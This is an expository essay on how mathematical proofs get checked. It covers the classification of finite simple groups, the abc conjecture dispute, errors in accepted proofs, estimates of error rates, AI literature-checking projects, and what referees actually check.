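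The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* quotes an estimate of some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. Referees judged the articles one at a time, so no single referee was responsible for checking whether the articles together covered every case.

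Daniel Gorenstein took charge of that question. In 1972 he presented a plan that starts by supposing the list is incomplete and considering the smallest group missing from it. He divided the possibilities for this group into cases and identified which were already settled in the literature and which were still open. Others worked on the open cases while he tracked their progress. The proof depended on closing every case, because only if all of them led to contradictions would it follow that no group was missing.

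The classification of finite simple groups was accepted before its proof was complete. Remmert and Waldecker date the general agreement that the work was finished to around 1980, and Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983. But one large class of groups, called quasithin, had been treated only partially, in unpublished work. Closing the gap turned out to require deep new mathematics, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published in 2004 in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages, several times the length of Wiles's papers. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for about twenty years without a complete proof.

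The theorem survived, and smaller faults in its proof were also repaired. Nathanson writes that when Gorenstein reread the original papers to write an exposition, he kept finding mistakes and could always patch them. Until he did so, Nathanson argues, the results in those papers were unproven assertions. That is right by the rules of mathematics, but the repairs also suggest that the experts' confidence had some basis other than the printed proofs. Perhaps they drew on years of experience with how such groups behave, which is hard to referee or pass on.

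Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began rewriting the whole proof in the 1980s, partly to put it in one place. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015), Solomon expected the new proof to fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The tenth volume came out in 2023 but did not complete the series. Gorenstein died in 1992, and four other prominent group theorists of his generation, John Conway, Bernd Fischer, Zvonimir Janko and Jon Alperin, died between 2020 and 2025. Few young mathematicians have reason to spend years on a problem that counts as solved, so the number of people able to check the new proof is shrinking while it is still being written.

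### A proof accepted in five weeks

On April 17, 2013, the *Annals* received a paper from Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire. The paper proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do, but nobody had proved such a result for any fixed bound before. The journal accepted the paper on May 21.

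Zhang's proof was accepted quickly even though he was little known, partly because the paper was clearly written and its methods were familiar. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that a result of this kind would follow if the primes were spread slightly more evenly among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … than anyone could prove. Zhang found that a weaker statement about this spread was enough, and proved it by extending techniques from the 1980s. Two of the people who had developed those techniques, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec, were among his referees. They knew where earlier attempts had failed, so they could go straight to the step that needed a new idea.

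Further checks followed within months. An online collaboration organized by Terence Tao reworked the argument and cut the bound from 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 by a different method.

Perelman's preprints took years to check and Zhang's paper took weeks, probably because Perelman's readers had to learn new methods and fill in many more omitted details. Length does not explain the difference, since Zhang's paper has 54 pages in print and Perelman's preprints have 68. Motivation doesn't either, since eager experts were available in both cases. Two examples can't show whether the new methods or the omitted details mattered more.

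| Proof | Length | Time to find | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 200-page manuscript, about 130 pages in print | seven years, plus one for the repair | two months to expose the gap; eight months from repair to publication |
| Poincaré conjecture | 68 pages | about seven years | over three years, by three pairs of authors |
| Kepler conjecture | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes | about nine years | about four years, by twelve referees who could not finish |
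| Finite simple groups | 10,000–15,000 pages | about thirty years, by over 100 people | article by article; last major gap closed about twenty years after the announcement |
| Bounded gaps between primes | 54 pages | several years | five weeks |

Checking took less calendar time than finding in every case where it can be timed from start to finish, but it is less certain that checking took less labor. If all six of Wiles's reviewers worked as hard as Katz, they spent a total of one year on the proof, compared with Wiles's seven. If the twelve Kepler referees each gave a fifth of their time for four years, they spent almost ten years of work, which is not far from what Hales and Ferguson may have spent. These are rough guesses, since nobody recorded the hours.

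The figures for finding are also too low because they include only the work of people who succeeded. Hamilton spent two decades on the Ricci flow before Perelman's preprints, and mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's claim for 350 years. Including this work would greatly increase the effort of finding relative to checking.

These are also five of the most closely examined proofs of their time. An ordinary paper is unlikely to get the same scrutiny, because it has only one or two referees, who have other work to do and don't correspond daily with the author. The table includes only proofs that mathematicians came to accept. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, released in 2012, would have no figure in the last column, because experts still disagree about whether it is a proof.

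## A dispute that checking has not settled: Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The radical of abc, written rad(abc), is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210, ten times c.

The radical is usually larger than c, and the conjecture limits the exceptions. As O'Neil states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), for every ε > 0 only finitely many such triples satisfy

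c > rad(abc)^(1 + ε).

One striking exception is

2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵.

Both sides equal 6,436,343, but the radical is only 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042. Since c is about the radical raised to the power 1.63, the triple is an exception for every ε up to 0.62. No single triple can refute the conjecture, because it allows finitely many exceptions for each ε.

Without the ε, the conjecture would be false. In the equation 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, the number 9ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8, so its radical is at most ¼(9ⁿ − 1). The factor 9ⁿ adds only the prime 3, so the radical of abc is at most ¾(9ⁿ − 1), which is less than c for every n.

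A proof of the conjecture would have large consequences. For example, it would nearly give Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is at least 4 and a, b and c are positive integers with no common factor. The radical of the three powers is at most abc, which is less than c³. Since cⁿ is at least c⁴, it is greater than the radical to the power 4/3. With ε = 1/3, the conjecture therefore allows only finitely many such solutions across all n ≥ 4.

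### Four papers and few readers

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, released four papers that he said proved the conjecture. They were about 500 pages long in total, and more than 700 when a journal printed them. The papers set out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), used terms such as "Hodge theaters", "log-shells" and "Theta-links", and relied on a large body of his earlier work.

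The number theorist Ivan Fesenko downloaded the papers at once and found them "impossible to understand", according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. Specialists in neighboring areas could not understand them either. That November, O'Neil argued that the conjecture was still unproved, because someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves.

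Some did try, at a workshop in Oxford in December 2015. Two of Mochizuki's Kyoto colleagues, Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita, who both said they had checked the whole proof, gave many of the talks, and Mochizuki answered questions by Skype. Scientific American reports that participants thought the best lecture was by Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, but it covered a result from a 2008 paper of Mochizuki's, not the new theory. Many outside experts still could not tell which steps they had to check, according to Project LANA (2026), an international group trying to formalize the argument.

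In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. They concluded that it failed and said so in a short report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. Scholze won a Fields Medal that August, and his opinion carried great weight.

The journal of Mochizuki's own institute nevertheless accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, which did not change the critics' minds. In *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, Fesenko defends the decision to publish there, writing that specially appointed editors made it and that 90 percent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry work in Japan. Anabelian geometry, the field on which the theory draws most, tries to recover geometric objects from certain groups of symmetries. The concentration of experts in Japan is a good reason to send the papers to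 a Japanese journal, but it also makes qualified referees from outside Mochizuki's circle hard to find.

### Corollary 3.12

Mochizuki wants an upper bound on the height of an elliptic curve, a number h that measures how complicated the curve is. (Wiles's proof also used elliptic curves.) A good enough bound implies the abc conjecture. To get one, he tries to show that multiplying the height by some number N greater than 1 makes almost no difference to it. If

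N × h ≤ h + C

for some small C, then h is at most C/(N − 1).

For ordinary numbers this looks hopeless, because raising x to the power N multiplies its logarithm by N. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and glues x in one copy to xᴺ in the other. Taking Nth powers preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. He therefore keeps the multiplication, discards the addition, and tries to reconstruct enough of it to measure heights in both copies.

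This kind of gluing preserves some information. Project LANA gives a toy example that matches the whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are remainders on division by 3. Both systems have infinitely many primes, and every nonzero element factors into primes in essentially one way, so one can pair off the primes and then their products. This pairing doesn't preserve sums, but it does preserve greatest common divisors, because they can be defined using multiplication alone.

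The dispute is over Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11. He calculates one quantity in two ways. The direct calculation gives a single value, while the other uses the gluing and the reconstruction and gives a range of possible values. If both are calculations of the same quantity, the single value must lie in the range, which gives the inequality he needs.

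Scholze and Stix reduced the argument to several copies of the real number line, joined by maps that stretch them. As Project LANA reconstructs their diagram, one route through it stretches lengths by the average of 1², 2², …, m², where m = (ℓ − 1)/2 and ℓ is a prime chosen at the start. The other route does not stretch them. For ℓ = 11 the average is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11, so treating all the lines as the same line implies that a length is eleven times itself. Allowing for this mismatch loosens the final inequality by a factor that grows like ℓ². In the simplified version above, this is roughly like replacing N × h ≤ h + C with N × h ≤ N × h + C, which is true whatever h is. Scholze and Stix concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

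Mochizuki agrees that the mismatch appears if one works inside a single number system, but he says that his argument never does so and that Scholze and Stix merged copies it has to keep apart. In his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025), he complains that they never proved that their simplified theory is logically related to his, and only stated their confidence that restoring the details would make no difference. He also says that they have turned down his offers of further discussion. Woit notes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that an earlier 65-page reply by Mochizuki never names them and refers to the "redundant copies school".

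James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share the critics' concerns, compares the theory to a program with a syntax error in one line. If the two halves of that line run on separate computers, neither computer reports an error. Boyd likens Scholze and Stix's approach to running the whole line on one computer. He makes the comparison in a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University (Woit, 2025).

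Mochizuki has a point about simplification, because a contradiction in a simplified argument counts against the original only if the simplification removed nothing essential. But this defends the proof against only one objection. It does not supply the missing explanation of why the two calculations concern the same quantity, which readers need even if Scholze and Stix are wrong.

### Joshi's repair

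Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks both sides are mistaken. Mochizuki's argument compares and averages quantities across many different versions of arithmetic, which he calls "arithmetic holomorphic structures". Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki asserted these versions exist but did not prove it, which leaves even Theorem 3.11 without a complete proof. He says Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that the versions cannot exist. Joshi says he has constructed them using perfectoid fields, a kind of number system that Scholze made prominent. He considers the abc conjecture proved by his own papers and Mochizuki's together.

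Neither side has accepted Joshi's argument. Without naming Joshi, Mochizuki dismisses the work as the writing of someone with no publications in the relevant fields and compares it to a chatbot's "hallucinations". According to Woit, Scholze also disagrees with Joshi, and the other experts Woit asked were pessimistic. These reactions are weak evidence about the mathematics because none of them identifies a faulty step. In 2025 Woit still hoped that Joshi would submit the proof to a reputable journal, whose referees could find such a step or vouch for the argument.

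### Two attempts to formalize the proof

By 2025 mathematicians had begun to ask whether a proof assistant could settle the dispute. Mochizuki became interested in Lean that July, when he attended a Tokyo conference online. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out five stages of work. The first is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and the second is the proof of Theorem 3.11 itself. The remaining stages cover the first two papers, the work from 1995 to 2015 on which they depend, and the numerical estimates.

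In April 2026 his group was in the early part of the first stage. He had split the disputed step by adding an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the published papers. The group had "skeletal" Lean code for getting from Theorem 3.11.5 to Corollary 3.12, and was still writing the code for getting from Theorem 3.11 to Theorem 3.11.5. The code took the earlier theory as given. Mochizuki was keeping it private until it contained more detail, but said it already recorded the logic of the final part in a form nobody could deny. He values Lean mainly for communication, because he considers the logic simple. He thinks people won't study the papers until they are confident that the theory is right, but can't become confident without studying them.

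How much such code proves depends on its assumptions. If a programmer enters "these two calculations give the same quantity" as an assumption, Lean will accept a short derivation of the inequality, but nobody disputes that the inequality follows from that assumption. Project LANA, which discussed an early version with Mochizuki's group, found that it still contained many "black boxes", parts whose contents nobody had yet written out, and was not a complete formal proof.

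Project LANA had been preparing its own formalization since 2023. Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan leads the project, and its core members include Kedlaya, the Lean experts Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, and Hoshi. Hoshi took part in the 2018 discussions and also belongs to Mochizuki's formalization group. The businessman Nobuo Kawakami, one of the project's financial backers, has offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that demonstrates an essential flaw in the theory. At five intensive meetings between February 2025 and February 2026, the members kept returning to an obstacle they called the "wall", in the same step that Scholze and Stix had rejected.

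When Project LANA tried to write the step in Lean, they had to ask what some of its words meant. Mochizuki writes that the output of his procedure is "linked" to its input. Project LANA observes that if this means only that some structure-preserving match exists between them, the claim is empty, because any two objects of this kind have such a match. For example, one can match two copies of the real line by sending x to x or by sending x to 11x. The inequality depends on which match Mochizuki uses.

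The group reduced the problem to one equation between two ways of matching a pair of real lines. One match comes directly from the elliptic curve, and the other comes from the reconstruction and depends on a choice called S. Mochizuki's proof needs at least one S for which the two matches agree. In its interim report of July 2026, Project LANA describes the claim that such an S exists as "not manifestly false" but has no proof of it. Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no formalizable proof. The group decided not to publish its Lean code with the report. ZEN University's announcement of the report, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), confirms that the group was still withholding judgment, as it had in March. The members could not say whether the gap was in the proof or in their own understanding of it.

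Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that Scholze and Stix had been right about the place of the gap and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A commenter objected, correctly, that Project LANA had rejected their diagnosis. The project's report argues that the final inequality compares quantities on the same side of the gluing, so the mismatch in their diagram does not by itself damage the proof. Woit, who calls his opinion non-expert, replied that Scholze and Stix had never claimed to prove the gap impossible to fix. After eight more years of study, still no one outside Mochizuki's circle had been able to extract a complete argument from the papers.

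### What a formal proof could settle

The mathematician Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's 2025 post, pointed out that Lean can settle the dispute only in Mochizuki's favor. If Mochizuki's proof is correct, someone who understands it and knows Lean can use it to derive the abc conjecture formally. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state and uses only basic concepts such as primes and powers, so readers could easily confirm that the formal theorem was the right one. They could then ignore the arguments about labels and copies. A formal proof of Corollary 3.12 alone would be less decisive, because its statement uses the theory's own vocabulary and the two sides would first have to agree on the definitions.

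If the proof has a gap that nobody can fill, a failed formalization would not settle the dispute, because Mochizuki could always blame the failure on the people who attempted it, or on Lean. Even if someone proved that Project LANA's equation is false, he could reply that the group had translated his theory wrongly. Chow thought that only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture would rule out that defense, and he doubted that anyone believes one exists. A formal proof by some unrelated method would establish the conjecture but would not show whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

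The main obstacle to formalizing Mochizuki's proof is now the disputed step rather than the amount of work. According to Anthropic, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way, but mathematicians could already explain every step of that proof to one another. To formalize Mochizuki's proof, someone needs an argument for the disputed step, and if the papers do not contain one, somebody has to find it. Finding it would be discovery, so the usual reasons for expecting checking to be easier would no longer apply.

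One case can't show how often checking fails in this way, and this one is famous because it is so unusual. A commenter on Woit's blog who signs as DL recalls pointing out errors in perhaps eight to ten claimed proofs over ten years. Typically the author spent a couple of days thinking DL had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to repair it, and withdrew the claim.

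## Errors that survived in accepted proofs, and how common they are

DL found errors in new proofs, which their authors usually withdrew within months. Mathematicians have accepted other faulty proofs and relied on them for decades.

### Four faulty proofs

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors, so Kempe set that country aside, colored the rest, and then tried to color it too. The hard case is when the country has five neighbors that use all four colors, such as red, blue, green, yellow and blue in order around it. To free blue for the country, Kempe changed one blue neighbor to yellow and the other to green. Changing a neighbor from blue to yellow means changing any yellow countries next to it to blue, then any blue countries next to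 those to yellow, and so on along a chain.

Either change works on its own, but Kempe made both at once, which can turn a yellow country and the green country next to it both blue. Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens in 1890 and showed that Kempe's method still proves that five colors are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved that four are enough in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time, according to Hales.

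In his lemma of 1910, Max Dehn claimed that if a disc in a three-dimensional space crosses itself, but not near its edge, then the same edge also bounds a disc that doesn't cross itself. To prove this, he cut the disc along the crossings and rejoined the pieces differently, but in 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found that this doesn't always remove the crossings. Dehn had used the lemma to justify an algebraic test for whether a closed curve is knotted, so the test also lacked a proof until Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma by a new method in 1957.

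Henri Dulac's theorem of 1923 concerns paths in the plane that follow an equation built from polynomials. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths close to it, and Dulac claimed that each such equation has only finitely many. He followed a path once around and compared its starting position x with the position where it came back. If infinitely many limit cycles piled up in one place, the series describing the return position would have to be simply x. Dulac concluded that the return position itself was x, so that every nearby path was closed and none was a limit cycle. But

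x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

has the same series as x when x is small and positive, and it equals x only at separate points, of which there are infinitely many. Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in the early 1980s. He and Jean Écalle published separate proofs about ten years later, each as long as a book.

Josip Plemelj's error lasted longest. When one follows the solutions of a system of linear differential equations around a point where the system breaks down, they come back changed, and a matrix describes the change. Hilbert's 21st problem is whether every choice of points and matrices comes from a well-behaved type of system called Fuchsian. In 1908 Plemelj answered yes. He could make the system Fuchsian at all but one of the points. His last step, for the remaining point, works only if the matrix there can be diagonalized. Ilyashenko and others came to doubt this step, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh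 found points and matrices for which no Fuchsian system exists.

Referees caught none of these errors. In each case the person who did was working on the same subject years later.

### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a lecture (slides in Voevodsky 2014, *Univalent Foundations*).

The first error was in a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov, published in full in 1991. Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that algebra could capture the shape of a space, up to continuous deformation, by recording its points, the paths between them, the deformations between paths, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky thought they had proved this for structures in which the composition of paths obeys the associative law exactly. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that these strict structures can't capture even the surface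 of an ordinary ball, so their main result had to be false.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed the error himself. Nautilus later quoted him as calling the result "plainly wrong."

He gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step, so the mistake might have been in either paper. Second, Kapranov and Voevodsky both had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers doubted the result enough to stop using it, but none challenged its authors. *Homotopy Type Theory*, an undated page on the website of a group of American mathematics institutes, still credits the two with proving Grothendieck's conjecture.

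Although a counterexample is normally the quickest way to settle whether a theorem is true, Simpson's took fifteen years to persuade one of the authors because it was itself a difficult argument to check.

Voevodsky's second error arose from an attempt to avoid an error by Spencer Bloch. In 1986 Bloch published an influential paper on algebraic cycles, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The correction replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, was not public until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander worked around Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and used it in their own work.

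In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false. He found a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

"This story got me scared," Voevodsky told his audience. He did not think the seminar participants had missed the mistake by accident. He believed that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Deligne's role was similar to Katz's in refereeing Wiles's proof.

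At about the same time, Voevodsky was starting a harder kind of higher-dimensional mathematics. He expected the proofs to be very difficult to read, and wondered who would catch his mistakes if much simpler ones took years to find. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant but could not find one. He conceded the error in his paper with Kapranov thirteen years later, so that concession cannot have turned him to computers, though he later used both stories to argue for them. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant and promoting a new foundation for mathematics designed for use in one.

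### Whether the theorem usually survives

Some of these theorems were false. Others were true, but their published proofs could not be repaired, so someone had to find new ones. A milder error is a gap that the author's own methods can close, like most of those Gorenstein patched in the papers on finite simple groups. Such gaps rarely become famous, so the well-known cases probably make errors look more serious than they usually are.

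| Claim | Published | Error found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colors | 1879 | 1890 | true; first proved in 1976 |
| Plemelj, Hilbert's 21st problem | 1908 | 1989, after earlier doubts | false |
| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | true; first proved in 1957 |
| Dulac, limit cycles | 1923 | early 1980s | new proofs in the early 1990s |
| Bloch's lemma | 1986 | soon after | true; one paragraph became 30 pages |
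| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 1991 | 1998, conceded 2013 | false |
| Voevodsky's lemma | 1992–93 | 1999–2000 | false; a weaker lemma was enough |

Mathematicians often say that most errors in proofs don't make the theorem false. Gwern writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that mathematicians often make errors in proofs but more rarely reject an idea they have long accepted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once admitted to four substantive errors in his published papers, and he writes in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* that none of them affected a paper's main message.

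When an accepted proof turns out to be wrong, nobody knows that the theorem has survived until someone repairs the proof. Between 1929 and 1957, topologists who wanted to use Dehn's lemma had neither a proof nor a counterexample. "Survived" can also mean that a weaker statement replaced the theorem, as with Voevodsky's lemma. Nathanson often finds mistakes in journal articles and says it doesn't matter whether he can fix them, because readers still can't rely on what is printed.

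Unnoticed errors can also spread to later work. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* describes one in a refereed paper that led at least one later author into further errors. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's list of failed proofs includes a 2010 theorem in quantum information by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio. In 2022 a group that included both of them reported an error in the proof, which put a number of established results in question.

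### Two estimates of the error rate

Ralph Boas, once the executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, supposedly remarked that most new results are true but that their proofs are plainly wrong perhaps half the time. This was the impression of an editor who had seen far more papers than most people, but it came with no sample, count or definition of "wrong".

The other familiar figure comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who said in talks for about ten years that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He withdrew this claim in *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019), explaining that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

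George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist, reviewed 84 papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and, unlike most reviewers, read them carefully. Lamport went through these reviews and judged that 28 of them reported a serious error (*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, 2022). Eleven of the 28, about two in five, reported a false result, which is 13 percent of all the papers. In the other 17, Bergman found a faulty proof but did not show that the result was false. Two of the false results were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman found errors.

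The papers Bergman reviewed were all in his specialty, ring theory, so they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 84 papers would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Lamport also had to decide from the reviews which mistakes were serious. He is reassured that he counted 17 errors in the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart, but he admits that the second time he could not decide about one review and classed it as error-free to match his earlier total. Bergman may also have missed errors, so the true figure for these papers could be higher.

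### What correction counts measure

Published corrections are easier to count than errors. In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of more than 130 pages of mathematicians' errors from antiquity to about 1900, listing who made each one, where it appeared, who found it and where they discussed it. Most were minor. The catalogue shows that famous mathematicians made mistakes but not how often, because Lecat did not count the sound papers and could list only errors already exposed in print.

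In 2013, Joseph Grcar tried to measure how common errors are by counting the share of papers for which a journal later published a correction. Lamport notes Grcar's caveat that authors report few errors this way.

In medicine, by comparison, 20 general medicine and cardiology journals published corrections to 557 articles over 18 months (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014). That is 4.2 per 100 articles, according to HealthDay's *Errata Frequently Seen in Medical Literature*, and about a quarter of the corrected articles had an error that materially changed how to interpret the data. Journals with more citations per article published more corrections. Their authors may make more mistakes, but it seems at least as likely that more people read those journals closely and that their editors are more willing to print corrections.

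Correction counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A field would have two corrections per 100 papers if 4 percent of its papers were wrong and journals corrected half of them, or if 40 percent were wrong and journals corrected one in twenty.

Correcting a mathematics paper can be hard. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, Stoimenow (2012) describes an error he found in the only proof of a main result in a research monograph. It had gone unnoticed for about 15 years, and other papers depended on the result. In June 2007 he sent the managing editor an eight-page note that largely repaired it. The authors replied that he might not understand the details of their work, and the editor told him that corrections had to come from the original authors. By June 2012 at least eight other journals had rejected the note, although one editor agreed there was a mistake.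 Stoimenow was in a long-running quarrel with one of the authors, whom he does not name, and he gives only his own side. If his account is fair, this error would not have appeared in any count of corrections. Aaronson's four errors might not have either, because he found it easier to admit them all in one blog post than to send separate corrections to journals.

### Searching the literature with AI

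AI can now read more papers than any group of reviewers could. Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (November 2025) describes a system that constructs its own proofs and compares them with those in each paper it checks. The reported error rates ranged from 3.6 percent in geometric topology to 11.4 percent in dynamical systems, and the rate was 13.6 percent in a smaller set of historical and general papers.

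These figures are unreliable. Rivin gives the number of papers as 37,000 in one place and 65,000 in another, and the error rate for category theory as both 0 and 6.1 percent. The system flagged seven papers by Euler, but for four of them the verdict was that Euler and the AI were both wrong. One of the system's explanations depends on the gaps between the numbers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, … growing without limit, but those gaps are always 1 or 2.

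A later project looked for explicit counterexamples, which are easier to verify. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes how he and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from preprints and try to refute them. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity:

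| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The 1.5 percent is only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also says that AI-written arguments, which are becoming more common, may be harder for a model to find errors in.

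The method tests theorems, not their proofs. It would have missed the error in Kempe's proof, because the four-color theorem is true. The share of papers with a seriously wrong proof could therefore be well above 6 percent. The papers were also preprints, many of which no referee had seen.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of about 28,000 papers that its Gemini 4 model had rewritten in Lean. An article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), counts 1,109 papers, or 4 percent, with a refuted key claim in their records. This is not yet an error rate, because the developers say that a mismatch doesn't mean the paper is wrong, and they have not contacted the authors. They add on the project's website, *Formal Papers*, that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals, so Gemini may have refuted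 claims that it mistranslated.

All reported errors need to be sorted by how serious they are. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of open-source language models and a test of how well models find problems in mathematics papers. It reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either can involve only a couple of symbols.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez of the University of Guadalajara reports having AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. Some of the five stated theorems that have counterexamples. In another, his own 2023 paper, a proof misdescribed certain objects, though the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author had told him about that error months earlier, but the published paper had not been corrected.

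He values the approach because he can quickly check the possible errors that the AI flags. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. But this saves time only on flagged papers, and he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the others.

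## What referees actually check: surveys, interviews and experiments

The papers that Bergman reviewed were already in print, so a referee had presumably read most of them before he did. Yet by Lamport's count, he found serious errors in a third of them. To find out what referees do with a proof, researchers have questioned editors and referees, collected referees' reports and, in a few studies, recorded where mathematicians look as they read.

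### What editors ask for

In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove describe a questionnaire they sent to 27 editors of mathematics journals in March 2009. Thirteen replied, and eleven of them said how much a referee should check. Six thought a referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought checking some of them was enough. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, checking some would be enough.

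On average, the editors guessed that 52 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Editors at top journals guessed 61 percent and those at middle-ranking journals about 43 percent, but each group had at most four editors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on much more evidence. Greiffenhagen, a sociologist in Hong Kong, interviewed 87 editors and eight people who worked for journal publishers, and collected about a hundred referees' reports on correctness. His interviewees agreed that the author bears the main responsibility for a proof. One said that the author was 100 percent responsible and the referee 85 percent. They wanted a referee to become reasonably convinced that a proof was correct, and the reports vary accordingly. Some referees certify that everything is correct, some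 say that they found no mistakes, and some admit that they did not check every detail. An editor who has already kept an author waiting for months may accept the paper even if the referee's report has little detail.

Most papers get only one referee, because editors consider the work too heavy to duplicate. Top journals often divide the work. They first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, which is the subject of Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. They have the proofs checked only if the answer is favorable, often by a younger mathematician, who is more willing to go through the details.

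The interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines. One said that 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. If writing a paper takes months, refereeing it in ten hours is many times faster, but partly because referees leave some things unchecked. One interviewee thought that refereeing a paper well is almost as hard as writing one.

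### Where referees look

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees began by saying that they do not read a paper line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, then for the step that everything else depends on. One said that an expert who has thought about a problem before may open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing that the difficulty has to be there. Another had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part. According to Greiffenhagen, the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen heard much the same from seven mathematicians, who seldom checked every detail and concentrated on results that looked surprising or suspicious.

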